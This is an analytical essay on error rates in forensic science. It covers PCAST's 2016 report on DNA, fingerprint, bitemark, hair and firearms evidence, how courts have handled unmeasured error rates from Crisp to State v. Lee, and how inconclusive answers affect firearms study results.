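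PCAST wrote that without an estimate of accuracy, an examiner's statement that two samples look alike is "scientifically meaningless" and has no value as proof. It borrowed an analogy from the judge in an early DNA case to explain that jurors who hear only that two patterns match can't tell whether the pattern is as common as a picture with two eyes or as rare as the Mona Lisa. Jurors seem to be bad at guessing how often examiners are wrong. In one online experiment, mock jurors estimated that a qualified examiner would falsely match two people's fingerprints about once in 5.5 million comparisons, and two people's bitemarks about once in a million.

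"No value" is too strong if it means that an unmeasured method carries no information. An examiner may be right far more often than chance even though nobody has counted her mistakes. But jurors could not tell how reliable her opinion was, and the experiment suggests that they would overestimate its reliability.

PCAST said it was offering guidance on science and leaving admissibility to the courts, but it did not always keep the two distinct. In an addendum the following January, PCAST (2017) described the report as having addressed when forensic testimony "should be deemed admissible". The two are hard to separate because Rule 702 requires courts to consider whether a method is reliable.

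### DNA

The report found that DNA analysis easily met its standard for validity when the sample came from one person or was a simple mixture from two. Researchers have measured each laboratory step and found it precise, and genetic databases show how rarely a profile would match by chance. Most of the remaining errors are human, such as swapping or contaminating samples.

Complex mixtures are harder to interpret because a surface that several people have touched may hold DNA from all of them in unknown proportions, and many different profiles may fit the result. Analysts had long used the combined probability of inclusion, which estimates how likely a random person would be to fit the mixture. PCAST rejected this method because it left so much to the analyst's judgment, but noted that newly published rules might help. It preferred probabilistic genotyping, in which software calculates how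 much more likely the data are if the suspect contributed than if he did not. PCAST accepted some of these programs for three-person mixtures in which each person supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. The published studies of four-person mixtures had each tested between 2 and 17 distinct mixtures, whereas medical geneticists would typically want hundreds of samples.

In the addendum, PCAST applied the 20 percent minimum to the suspect's share of the DNA instead of the smallest contributor's. The DFS Science Advisory Board, which advises the crime laboratory in Washington, D.C., noted that the two conclusions differed slightly. For example, if the suspect supplied 40 percent of the DNA and someone else 10 percent, only the addendum's wording would cover the sample.

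### Bitemarks, shoeprints and hair

Bitemark examiners assume that people's front teeth differ and that skin records the differences. In 1984, researchers measured 397 bites in wax and put the chance of two being the same at less than one in six trillion. They assumed that the measurements were unrelated to one another, and they never compared the bites. Another team later compared 344 dental casts and found 32 five-tooth matches, although under the earlier assumption the chance of finding even one was less than one in a million.

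Skin makes the problem worse because it stretches and distorts the mark. When 38 certified examiners judged whether photographs of 100 injuries showed enough evidence to say if each was a human bite, they agreed unanimously on only four. In two studies of bites made in pig skin with known teeth, certified examiners had false positive rates of roughly one in six. PCAST concluded that bitemark analysis was far from valid and advised against spending much money on trying to make it valid.

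PCAST found no appropriate study of whether examiners can use the cuts and nicks in a sole to identify the particular shoe that left a print. It left aside whether they can recognize a shoe's make and size, which it did not consider an inherently difficult problem.

The report reviewed a Justice Department document that called microscopic hair comparison "valid and reliable" based on a few studies from the 1970s and 1980s. The department also cited a 2002 study in which FBI scientists used DNA to recheck hairs from real cases. Of 80 hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable from the known sample, 9 (11 percent) came from someone else.

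In its addendum, PCAST called the 11 percent figure a "stunningly high error rate," but it is the share of reported matches that were wrong, not a false positive rate. The figure may be too low because the study used mitochondrial DNA, which relatives in the same maternal line share. Some of the other 71 matches could therefore have been wrong.

### Fingerprints

In a 1984 publication, the Justice Department described fingerprinting as "infallible". In 2011, FBI researchers published the first study designed to measure its accuracy. They made the test hard by searching each print against a database of 58 million and choosing one of the closest wrong candidates. Examiners reached a definite answer on non-matching pairs 3,628 times and wrongly reported a match in six, a false positive rate of 0.17 percent, or 1 in 604.

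To allow for chance, PCAST then calculated the upper bound with the exact binomial method. It looked for the error rate p at which examiners would make six or fewer errors in 3,628 comparisons only 5 percent of the time:

sum from k = 0 to 6 of C(3628, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(3628 − k) = 0.05

Here k is the number of errors, and C(3628, k) is the number of ways to choose which k comparisons go wrong. The solution is an error rate of about 0.33 percent, or 1 in 306. At that rate, 3,628 comparisons would produce about 12 errors on average, so six would be unusually few. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the formula treats every comparison as independent, but these came from 169 examiners looking at only 224 non-matching pairs.

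Examiners did much worse in a 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police laboratory, making 42 false positives in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. The test was also easier, because the researchers had not used a large database to find lookalikes. The researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 were clerical errors but could not be certain. PCAST would not exclude them, because discarding errors after seeing the results can make almost any method look good.

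PCAST nevertheless found fingerprint analysis foundationally valid, provided that examiners tell jurors about both upper bounds and explain that the rate in real cases may be higher. It was more worried about how examiners apply the method. FBI scientists had found that in more than 90 percent of identifications, examiners changed the features they had marked in the crime-scene print after seeing the suspect's. In a small 2006 experiment, five examiners looked again at pairs of prints they had matched years earlier, but were led to believe the prints were the ones from the Mayfield error. Four no longer reported a match. PCAST wanted every laboratory to make examiners record their analysis of the crime-scene print before looking at a known print.

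### Firearms

Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Their professional association lets them report a match when the marks are in "sufficient agreement". PCAST called this standard circular because the association defines sufficient agreement as agreement that convinces the examiner that another gun is extremely unlikely to have made the marks.

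Many studies of firearms examiners found almost no errors, but most had a design that made the task too easy. In a closed-set study, examiners match bullets to a group of guns that always includes the right one, so they can score perfectly by choosing the closest match. Even without that guarantee, each answer in a set narrows the options for the others. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center compared this to a Sudoku puzzle. When the Miami-Dade laboratory included two cartridge cases or bullets whose gun was missing from the set, the false positive rate rose about a hundredfold.

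The Defense Forensic Science Center paid for a black-box study by the Ames Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory with no ties to law enforcement. The researchers bought 25 new pistols of the same model and gave each of 218 examiners 15 separate comparisons. On the 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, examiners correctly excluded the gun 1,421 times, reported a false match 22 times, and answered "inconclusive" 735 times. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers, a choice that other researchers dispute, and divided 22 by the remaining 1,443 to get a false-match rate of about 1 in 66.

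| Study | False positives among conclusive comparisons | Estimated rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI fingerprints | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade fingerprints | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade fingerprints, without suspected clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |
| Four closed-set firearms studies | 2 of 10,207 | 1 in 5,103 | 1 in 1,612 |
| Miami-Dade firearms, partly open set | 4 of 192 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 21 |
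| Ames firearms | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

PCAST found that firearms analysis lacked foundational validity because it had only one appropriate study, which had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The evidence for firearms and fingerprint analysis differed less than PCAST's opposite conclusions imply. PCAST found fingerprint analysis foundationally valid based on two studies whose error rates differed by a factor of 25. Police laboratories had run both, and only the FBI's had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The error rate in the firearms study fell between those two rates, and the Ames Laboratory, which ran it, had no stake in the result. In its addendum, PCAST acknowledged that judges would have to decide whether one good study, together with several imperfect ones, was enough for the law.

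### Objections and replies

On the day the report was released, the Justice Department said that PCAST had ignored "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet PCAST's own criteria, and that this omission "discredits" the report as a thorough evaluation. Attorney General Loretta Lynch also said that the department would not adopt the report's recommendations on admissibility. PCAST asked for the missing studies and received responses from 26 parties, who cited more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. In late December the department told PCAST that it had no additional studies to offer, so its objection that the report was incomplete failed.

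Many forensic organizations argued that there are other ways to validate a method, such as examiners' long experience, professional training and accreditation, and research on how much fingerprints vary. One committee of fingerprint specialists pointed out that doctors often rely on experience when studies are lacking. PCAST replied that doctors treat patients with their consent and for their benefit, while the rules of evidence require an expert's methods to be reliable. It added that none of its critics had identified another way to find out how often examiners are right. PCAST also disagreed with a committee of hair specialists, which acknowledged that nobody knew the error rate for hair comparison but said that this did not make the field "any less scientific".

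The fingerprint committee's better argument was that laboratories might spend their limited research budgets on black-box studies instead of developing objective methods to replace human judgment. PCAST agreed that this could be a mistake for fingerprints, which already had two such studies. It said that practitioners of untested methods could either measure their error rates or stop testifying and develop an objective method.

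Firearms specialists defended studies that use sets, because examiners often begin real cases by sorting the ammunition from a crime scene. Stephen Bunch, who had helped run one such study at the FBI, conceded that the answers in a set are not independent, but thought researchers could correct for this. His corrected estimate of the error rate, from only eight examiners, had an upper bound of 4.3 percent, about twice that of the Ames study. PCAST replied that examiners testify in court that they can link ammunition to one particular gun, not that they can sort it.

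The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories (2016) complained that PCAST had cast commonly used disciplines "in an unfavorable light". The Justice Department, like Kaminar, thought PCAST should account for a second examiner's review, and it proposed multiplying the two examiners' error rates. The Miami-Dade fingerprint study provides some evidence that a second review helps. Second examiners checked 15 of the 42 false positives and repeated none, excluding 13 and calling 2 inconclusive. PCAST agreed that blind checking would probably reduce errors, but thought 15 cases were too few to estimate by how much. It rejected multiplying the error rates because difficult prints may mislead both examiners.

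David Kaye's criticisms were narrower and about what the numbers mean. He disputed the 5 percent limit and wrote on his blog, Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law, about a "false-positive fallacy" in the first court opinion to discuss the report. PCAST may have encouraged such mistakes by telling courts that the fingerprint error rate could be as high as "1 error in 306 cases", when it meant 306 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people. But the report's appendix included the formula for the chance that a reported match is right.

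The two fingerprint studies give very different likelihood ratios. Examiners in the FBI's study recognized 92.5 percent of true matches, which gives a ratio of about 560. At the false positive rate in the Miami-Dade study, the ratio could not exceed 24, even if examiners had recognized every true match. A jury should give a reported match very different weight depending on which figure is closer to the truth.

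In January 2021, the Justice Department published a longer rebuttal of the report. The department denied that comparing forensic patterns is a form of metrology, the science of measurement, as PCAST had assumed, and that only multiple black-box studies could validate a method or establish its error rate. It also argued that no single rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case. This last point is correct, but it is a reason to measure error rates for more kinds of sample and more laboratories. The dispute over metrology matters less, because researchers can measure how often examiners are wrong when they say that two samples share a source, whatever the discipline is called.

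### What researchers have measured since

The newest large fingerprint study supports the FBI's earlier result more than Miami-Dade's. In 2025, Austin Hicklin and colleagues reported on 156 examiners who compared prints from searches of the FBI's current database, which holds more people's prints and so more potential lookalikes. About 0.2 percent of the examiners' answers on non-matching pairs were false matches, and they wrongly excluded about 4 percent of matching pairs. The false-match rate would be somewhat higher by PCAST's method, because the study's total includes inconclusive answers and prints that examiners judged unusable.

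Firearms analysis now has a second black-box study, which the FBI ran with the Ames Laboratory, but its error rate depends heavily on how one treats inconclusive answers. Researchers at West Virginia University were already studying shoeprints when PCAST wrote its addendum, and they published error rates in 2020.

PCAST also recommended that NIST, which had no stake in the outcome, evaluate forensic methods every year, and that Congress give it $4 million to do so. NIST has since published several reviews of forensic methods' scientific foundations, though not at that pace. In 2023 it agreed with PCAST about bitemarks, finding no adequate support for the ideas that front teeth are unique, that skin records them accurately, or that examiners can interpret the marks reliably. Its reviewers reported in a 2021 draft on DNA mixtures that laboratories had not released enough data for outsiders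 to judge their methods' reliability. Many laboratories had tested their software privately, but defendants have difficulty challenging an error rate that outsiders cannot check.

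## What have courts done when no error rate was known?

Courts have usually let the jury hear the evidence anyway. When a defendant objects that nobody has measured how often a forensic method is wrong, judges tend to answer that courts have accepted the method for decades, that the expert puts the error rate at zero, or that the defense can raise the problem on cross-examination. Some judges limit what the expert may claim or order a hearing on the method's reliability, but judges seldom exclude a familiar method altogether. In contrast, courts usually exclude polygraph evidence, even though researchers have published error rates for it.

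### Relying on long acceptance

In *United States v. Crisp*, a 2003 bank robbery case, the prosecution's expert matched a palm print on a note to the defendant. The Fourth Circuit upheld the decision to admit her testimony, mainly because courts and examiners had long relied on such comparisons. The majority thought *Daubert* did not require judges to re-examine a familiar kind of expertise whenever a party offered it. Judge Blane Michael dissented, pointing out that nothing in *Daubert* exempts the methods that courts were already using in 1993.

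Michael's argument was stronger. American courts began admitting fingerprints in the 1910s, about a century before anyone ran a large study of examiners' accuracy, so a modern judge can't learn from the early rulings how accurate examiners are. Even many later rulings add little if each judge relied on the ruling before. Kentucky's highest court also relied on earlier rulings in 1999, when it held that trial judges could accept the reliability of hair comparison without a hearing.

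### Accepting an error rate of zero

Other judges have accepted an expert's assurance that a method is error-free. In *United States v. Havvard* (2000), the government claimed that fingerprint identification has an error rate of zero. A federal judge in Indiana called the claim "breathtaking" but admitted the testimony because the government conceded that individual examiners can make mistakes. The Seventh Circuit affirmed in 2001, repeating an FBI expert's testimony that the error rate was essentially zero and that review by a second examiner reduced the remaining risk.

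The government distinguished the method's error rate from the examiner's. If the method can't give a wrong answer when correctly applied, then every wrong answer must come from someone misapplying it, and the method's error rate is zero by definition. That figure doesn't help a juror, because an examiner had to apply the method to the defendant's print.

The trial judge in *Havvard* also reasoned that lawyers had been testing fingerprint evidence in court for a hundred years, with defendants' liberty and sometimes their lives at stake. But trials, like other casework, rarely reveal the right answer. Pat Skene (2018), in *Up to the Courts*, contrasts forensic examiners with a car mechanic who replaces the fuel pump and learns that she misdiagnosed the problem when the car still doesn't start. Skene retells Judge Jed Rakoff's story of a firearms examiner who also claimed an error rate of zero,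 on the grounds that every defendant he had testified against had been convicted.

### Leaving it to cross-examination

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court said the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence is through vigorous cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions. Judges often cite this passage when a method's error rate is unknown. It suits cases where the judge has already found the method reliable enough and the lawyers disagree about details.

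Cross-examination works badly when the error rate is unknown. A lawyer can get an examiner to admit that nobody has measured it, but jurors then have to guess, and they tend to guess far too low. According to Skene, one purpose of error-rate studies is to describe an expert's limits in terms that laypeople can use. Without them, jurors have only the examiner's confidence and their own preconceptions about forensic science to rely on. Cross-examination is also difficult when a method depends on subjective judgment, because the lawyer can't inspect the examiner's thinking.

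### A judge who limited fingerprint testimony, then changed his mind

Judge Louis Pollak of the federal court in Philadelphia made the most famous attempt at a compromise in January 2002, and it lasted about nine weeks. He was preparing to try Carlos Ivan Llera Plaza and two other men on drug and murder charges. He accepted that fingerprints are unique and permanent, but he didn't accept that this made examiners accurate. The examiners used a method called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification), in which an examiner studies the crime-scene print, compares it with a known print, decides whether they share a source, and passes the work to a second examiner.

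Pollak found that ACE-V failed most of the *Daubert* factors. Nobody had tested it scientifically, its error rate was unknown, and examiners had no uniform standard for how much similarity was enough. It was generally accepted, but chiefly by fingerprint examiners. He therefore let the experts show the jury how the prints resembled each other but barred them from saying that a print was the defendant's.

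This kind of limit keeps the examiner from overstating the evidence, but a juror who sees a dozen similarities will probably still conclude that the prints match, without any way of knowing how often two people's prints look that similar. Skene reports that courts have been more willing to impose such limits than to exclude experts, and that critics think the limits can mislead jurors.

The government asked Pollak to reconsider. His first ruling had relied on the written record of another case, so this time he heard witnesses in person, and in March he withdrew the ruling and admitted the testimony in full. He gave several reasons:

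- He now regarded fingerprint comparison as a technical specialty rather than a science, so that under *Kumho Tire* its acceptance among examiners counted for more.
- English police had recently stopped requiring a minimum number of matching points, which brought their practice close to the FBI's and made the lack of a numerical standard less troubling.
- He had no evidence that the FBI examiners' error rate was unacceptably high.

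The last reason is the weakest. The FBI had shown Pollak several years of proficiency tests with very few errors. A former Scotland Yard examiner testified for the defense that the tests were absurdly easy, and Pollak largely agreed. He then relied on the defense's failure to produce any examples of FBI misidentifications. That effectively required the defendants to show that the method was unreliable, although the party offering an expert is supposed to show that the expert's method is reliable.

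Pollak still wanted better research, but he thought that excluding the testimony until someone did it would make "the best the enemy of the good". This is a serious argument if the evidence is usually right, but without an error rate he couldn't know how often it was right.

### United States v. Mitchell and the years after it

Pollak had first relied on the record from the case of Byron Mitchell, who was accused of driving the getaway car in an armored car robbery. In 1999, Mitchell's lawyers brought the first major *Daubert* challenge to fingerprint evidence. The trial judge heard witnesses for five days and admitted the evidence, and the Third Circuit upheld that decision in *United States v. Mitchell* in April 2004.

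Before the trial, the FBI sent the two disputed prints and Mitchell's known prints to state crime laboratories, and several of them failed to report a match. The defense treated these failures as errors, but the Third Circuit replied that they would be false negatives, while Mitchell needed to worry about false positives. The distinction was correct and more careful than most judges' treatment of error rates, though calling the failures false negatives assumes that the disputed prints were Mitchell's. The results also showed that competent laboratories could disagree about the same prints.

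The court acknowledged that nobody had measured the false positive rate precisely, but inferred that it was low because defendants have a strong incentive to expose false matches and few had done so. One week after the decision, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield after wrongly matching his fingerprint to one from the Madrid bombing investigation. The mistake was discovered because the Spanish police were examining the same print and matched it to someone else, a check that few defendants have.

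The Third Circuit declined to rule that fingerprint evidence was always admissible, and it held that the trial judge should not have treated the uniqueness of small areas of a print as beyond dispute. Later courts still cited the case as though it had settled the question of admissibility.

A few judges excluded some or all of the fingerprint evidence before them. In 2005, the highest court in Massachusetts accepted ordinary fingerprint comparison but excluded testimony from an examiner who had combined several partial prints, none good enough by itself, on the theory that one hand had left them all at the same moment. The prosecution had not shown that combining prints this way was reliable. In 2007, Judge Susan Souder of Baltimore County excluded all fingerprint evidence from the capital murder case against Bryan Rose. Federal prosecutors then took over the case, and a federal judge admitted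 the evidence in 2009.

### State v. Lee

New Jersey's highest court has now asked for the inquiry that most courts had skipped, in the case of French Lee, who was convicted of two burglaries that took place at a Moorestown restaurant in September 2018. A detective found one fingerprint on a pizza oven after the first burglary and four on the bottom of the cash register after the second. A database search returned Lee as a possible match, and an examiner using the ACE-V method attributed all five prints to him. No other evidence directly linked him to the crimes.

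Before the trial, Lee's public defender cited the reports by PCAST and the National Research Council. The prosecutor answered that New Jersey courts had admitted fingerprints for about a century. The trial judge agreed without hearing any witnesses, noting that nobody had shown him a decision holding ACE-V unreliable. A state appeals panel reversed the convictions in April 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *NJ Court Questions Century-old Fingerprint Evidence Protocol* (2025), the panel was concerned partly about examiners picking false positives out of fingerprint databases.

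The state appealed. Lee's lawyers argued in their *Supplemental respondent brief* (2025) that no New Jersey court had ever examined the reliability of fingerprint evidence. In the *State's combined response to amicus briefs* (2026), the prosecution relied on the "well-established consensus" among other courts and said that a costly hearing would only re-establish what everyone already knew.

On June 29, 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously agreed with Lee that a hearing was needed. Chief Justice Stuart Rabner (2026), in *State v. French G. Lee*, wrote that the trial judge could not rely on historical practice once the defense had raised legitimate questions about reliability. The four federal appeals decisions the prosecution had cited, including *Mitchell*, came before the PCAST report and so could not have considered its error rates. Rabner also quoted the law professor Brandon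 Garrett, who found that many judges since *Daubert* had admitted fingerprint evidence without examining it carefully, either by treating its reliability as common knowledge or by following earlier decisions.

Rabner took no position on whether fingerprint evidence is reliable. In a footnote, he pointed out that PCAST had found the method foundationally valid, which neither side had mentioned in the trial court argument. The public defender had also told the trial judge that one study showed an error rate of 1 in 306 and another 1 in 18. These figures were slightly wrong because they are PCAST's upper confidence bounds, not the rates the studies observed.

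The evidence against Lee looks stronger than any of those figures suggests. The examiner matched the five prints to four different fingers and found 18 to 34 points of similarity in each. A stranger might have one fingerprint that resembles one of Lee's, but is much less likely to have four. The five matches are not independent, however, because an examiner who has attributed one print to a suspect may be more inclined to attribute the next.

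The court left Lee's conviction in place and appointed a retired appeals judge, Carmen Messano, to hear experts and report on whether the fingerprint evidence at Lee's trial meets New Jersey's version of the *Daubert* standard. If it does, the judge will also report on whether courts should limit such evidence and what the limits should be, including any new jury instructions. If the court finds the evidence unreliable, Lee's conviction can't stand. The court has used the same procedure before to examine other kinds of evidence, such as eyewitness identification and testimony given after hypnosis.

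The New Jersey Supreme Court (2026) recalled Messano to service from September 1, 2026, to March 1, 2027, or until further order. He must update the court every 90 days, and both sides will have 30 days to file briefs after his report. There was no public report of a hearing by early October 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NJ Supreme Court Issues Landmark Decision on Reliability of Fingerprint Evidence* (2026) calls the ruling a "paradigm shift", but the firm represented the Innocence Project, which had asked for the hearing. Messano may well find that the newer studies support fingerprint evidence, which would at least give New Jersey courts a record to cite instead of tradition.

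### The gunshot-residue reversals

Two other state supreme courts overturned murder convictions that summer because of evidence about gunshot residue, the particles that escape when a gun fires. Neither decision seems to have depended on a measured error rate.

In Connecticut, police tested a jacket and pants belonging to Rashad Sellers, whom cameras had recorded near a fatal shooting in Stamford. Residue from a gun's primer typically contains lead, barium and antimony. Analysts call a particle "characteristic" of residue if it contains all three, "consistent" with it if it contains two, and "commonly associated" with it if it contains one. The state's expert found six particles on Sellers's clothes, all containing only lead. Lead particles also come from solder, batteries, paint and roadside soil. Nobody had seen Sellers with a gun, and police never found one. The jury convicted him, and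 the judge sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

Sellers's lawyer had asked for a hearing on the method's reliability. He offered the judge a 2021 guide in which ASTM International, a standards organization, told laboratories not to draw conclusions from such particles alone. He also argued that the expert should have considered the particles' shape. The judge refused a hearing because gunshot-residue analysis was so well established. The prosecutor said the method had passed such hearings "time and time and time and time again", but neither side could name such a hearing on appeal, and the Connecticut Supreme Court found none.

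That court ordered a new trial on August 25 in *State v. Sellers* (2026), published by LAW.co. It held that even when a method is well established, a judge must consider new evidence that casts doubt on it before deciding whether to hold a hearing. It did not hold that the method was unreliable or that Sellers was certain to get a hearing. However, in January 2024, about six months after the trial, the state laboratory had told its analysts not to report these particles routinely, and by September 2025 it had dropped the category.

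The state argued that extensive cross-examination had made any mistake harmless. The expert had conceded under questioning that she couldn't say whether the particles came from a gun. The justices disagreed with the state because they thought jurors give experts great credence and cross-examination often fails to undo it. The same reasoning counts against leaving missing error rates to cross-examination, as some judges do.

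The opinion does not discuss error rates, but the jury lacked a very similar figure: how often people who have not fired a gun have six lead particles on their clothes. If that is common, the result is almost no evidence that Sellers fired a gun.

The Massachusetts case concerned Keith Williams, convicted of killing Dawnn Jaffier at a Boston parade in 2014. The state's highest court ordered a new trial on September 22. According to the Dorchester Reporter's *SJC orders new trial for man convicted of murdering Dawnn Jaffier* (2026), prosecutors could have used a finding of three particles of residue, but the expert found two, and the prosecution never explained to the jury why two were still enough. Carolyn Muyskens (2026), a reporter for the legal news service Law360, wrote that the court ruled the trace residue was improperly admitted. The two accounts are consistent if the result had no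 adequate foundation without that explanation.

Raising the minimum particle count should reduce how often an analyst falsely links someone to a gun because of stray contamination, but it should also make the analyst miss more people who did fire one. An expert who goes below the usual minimum therefore needs to show how much the false positive rate rises. Neither news report includes such a figure.

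### Bitemarks and hair

Courts admitted bitemark evidence for decades and have mostly corrected the resulting errors case by case. At Steven Chaney's 1987 murder trial in Texas, a dentist testified that there was a one-in-a-million chance that someone else had made a bite on the victim. The state's highest criminal court declared Chaney innocent in 2018, after that testimony had lost its scientific support.

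Frank Seay, a federal judge in Oklahoma, was early to apply *Daubert* to hair comparison, which had helped convict Ron Williamson. Reviewing Williamson's death sentence in 1995, Seay found no indication that the method met any of the *Daubert* requirements. An appeals court agreed in 1997 that Williamson should have a new trial, but its reason was that his lawyer had served him badly, and it said *Daubert* was the wrong test for reviewing a state conviction. DNA tests cleared Williamson in 1999.

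### The polygraph, a method with published error rates

Polygraph examiners have not had an easier time in court than bitemark dentists did, which suggests that a known error rate is not the key to admission. A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while someone answers questions, and researchers have repeatedly tested how well examiners use it to tell truth from lies. In 2003, a committee of the National Research Council reviewed 57 of these studies and concluded that tests about specific incidents performed well above chance but well short of perfection.

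Most American courts nonetheless exclude polygraph results or admit them only if both sides agree. New Mexico is the main exception. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials. Edward Scheffer, an airman charged with using methamphetamine, wanted to tell the court-martial that he had passed a polygraph. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there was no consensus that the polygraph was reliable, citing estimates of its accuracy ranging from 87 percent to little better than a coin toss.

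Justice Stevens, dissenting, cited many studies that put polygraph accuracy at 85 to 90 percent and noted that even the critics' studies put it around 70 percent. He added that a polygraph more often wrongly accuses a truthful person than clears a liar, so a passed test should be more trustworthy than a failed one. His reasoning is sound. If 10 percent of liars pass and 20 percent of truthful people fail, then truthful people pass eight times as often as liars, while liars fail only four and a half times as often as truthful people.

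Courts have reasonable grounds for excluding polygraphs. People can learn to beat the test, laboratory volunteers have less at stake than defendants, and jurors might defer to the result instead of judging honesty themselves. In *United States v. Cordoba*, a California drug case, a federal judge excluded a polygraph partly because nobody had a reliable error rate for tests in real cases, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in 1999. The lack of a reliable error rate is a good objection, but it applied equally to fingerprint evidence, which the same courts were admitting.

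The difference probably has more to do with habit and with who wants the evidence than with error rates. Police and prosecutors relied on fingerprints long before anyone asked for a rate, whereas courts had rejected the polygraph's forerunner in *Frye* and never got used to the polygraph. Defendants are also often the ones who offer polygraph results. Publishing an error rate may have hurt the polygraph, since an opponent can attack an accuracy figure of 85 percent more easily than a witness's claim that he is never wrong.

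### How well do judges understand error rates?

For *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed a representative national sample of 400 state trial judges by telephone, asking how each would apply the *Daubert* factors. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 4 percent gave an answer that showed a clear understanding of error rates, and only 6 percent did so for testing. For general acceptance, the older *Frye* test, 82 percent did. The survey is 25 years old, and the researchers had to judge what counted as a clear answer in an unprepared conversation. A judge with briefs and experts may do better. Still, the gap between 4 and 82 percent is too large to dismiss, and it may help explain why judges so often rely on general acceptance.

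For *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014), John Meixner and Shari Diamond read about 200 federal trial court opinions. Judges rarely discussed a numerical error rate, but they often discussed how an expert's method could produce a wrong answer, for example through poor data or an unexamined alternative explanation. These discussions were closely linked to whether they admitted the evidence. Meixner and Diamond argue that the discussions amount to an error-rate analysis. Identifying possible mistakes is relevant to reliability, but a judge who does so still doesn't know how often those mistakes happen.

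For *The Myth of the Reliability Test* (2018), Brandon Garrett and Chris Fabricant collected 229 state criminal decisions that quoted the reliability requirement added to Rule 702 in 2000. The courts almost always admitted the evidence, usually by citing earlier decisions or the expert's qualifications. Most of these rulings came before judges had absorbed the PCAST report. In a later review of fingerprint opinions, which Rabner cites, Garrett found that courts have since discussed the report in varying detail and that some have held more thorough hearings. The change so far is therefore clearer in judges' discussion of the evidence than in their decisions about excluding it.

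### Are courts stricter in civil cases?

Critics of forensic science often say that judges apply *Daubert* more strictly in civil cases than in criminal cases, where liberty is at stake, and the outcomes broadly fit that claim. In a 2000 review of reported decisions, law professor Michael Risinger found that civil defendants won about two-thirds of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants seldom succeeded against the prosecution's. Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill of the RAND Corporation studied 399 federal civil opinions and found that judges rejected a larger share of expert evidence as unreliable in the years after *Daubert*. Jennifer Groscup and colleagues examined almost 700 criminal appeals from 1988 to 1998 and found no comparable change.

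These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. In the appeals that Groscup studied, trial judges had admitted nearly all the prosecution's experts and fewer than one in ten of the defense's. But convicted defendants bring most criminal appeals, and they challenge rulings they lost. When a judge excludes a prosecution expert and the jury acquits, there is usually no appeal. The reported decisions that Risinger studied have a similar problem, since judges tend not to write opinions about routine rulings.

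The evidence is weaker still for the narrower claim that courts apply the error-rate factor itself more strictly in civil cases. Courts excluded the testimony of Carlson, the tire expert in *Kumho Tire*, and admitted that of the FBI's expert in *Havvard*, a criminal case, though neither had a measured error rate. But they rejected Carlson's testimony mainly because nobody else used his test. Handwriting cases allow a better comparison because the method is the same. In *Almeciga v. Center for Investigative Reporting*, a 2016 civil case about a disputed signature, Judge Rakoff excluded a handwriting expert after considering studies of how often such experts are wrong. The Fourth Circuit had upheld handwriting evidence in *Crisp*, a criminal case. But in *United States v. Hines*, a 1999 criminal case, a federal judge in Boston barred a handwriting expert from naming the author of a robbery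 note, so whether a case is civil or criminal doesn't settle the outcome.

The difference is partly due to money. A drug company facing thousands of lawsuits can pay epidemiologists to find flaws in the plaintiffs' science. Lee's public defender came to court with two government reports and no witnesses, and Rabner wrote that it was "far from ideal" to ask a judge, without supporting experts, to bar evidence that courts had admitted for decades. He advised defense lawyers to contact the public defender's forensic science unit before filing such a challenge.

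## Does an "inconclusive" answer count as an error?

An examiner who answers "inconclusive" hasn't claimed that two samples match or that they differ, so she has said nothing false but hasn't given the right answer either. Researchers have to decide how to count her answer when they calculate an error rate. In the largest study of firearms examiners, this decision can change the false positive rate for cartridge cases from about 1 percent to more than 50 percent. The most sensible solution is to publish how often examiners gave each answer instead of a single rate. That would not correct the study's other weaknesses, such as its reliance on volunteers and its small number of guns.

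### The second Ames study

PCAST had called for another black-box study of firearms examiners, so the FBI paid the Ames Laboratory to run one from 2016 to 2020. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports that examiners made 20,130 comparisons, 8,640 to measure accuracy and the rest to measure consistency.

The accuracy results come from *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022). The researchers mailed sets of bullets and cartridge cases to 173 volunteer examiners in 41 states. Each set held one item of unknown origin and two from a known gun, and in about a third of the sets the unknown item came from that gun. To make the task difficult, the researchers used steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and many pistols made one after another on the production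 line. They also told examiners to skip the check by a colleague that a laboratory would normally do.

Examiners could identify the gun, eliminate it, or choose one of three grades of inconclusive. Grade A means the marks agree somewhat but not enough for an identification, grade B means they show neither agreement nor disagreement, and grade C means they disagree but not enough for an elimination. The table omits 139 sets that examiners called unsuitable or gave no clear answer for.

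| Answer | Bullets, same gun | Bullets, different guns | Cartridge cases, same gun | Cartridge cases, different guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,076 | 20 | 1,056 | 26 |
| Inconclusive A | 127 | 268 | 177 | 177 |
| Inconclusive B | 125 | 848 | 140 | 637 |
| Inconclusive C | 36 | 745 | 22 | 620 |
| Elimination | 41 | 961 | 25 | 1,375 |
| Total | 1,405 | 2,842 | 1,420 | 2,835 |

The study reported false positive rates of 0.66 percent for bullets and 0.93 percent for cartridge cases, and false negative rates of 2.87 and 1.87 percent, respectively. These rates differ slightly from simple division because the researchers used a statistical model that gives each examiner a separate error rate. This was reasonable because only ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 false identifications of bullets.

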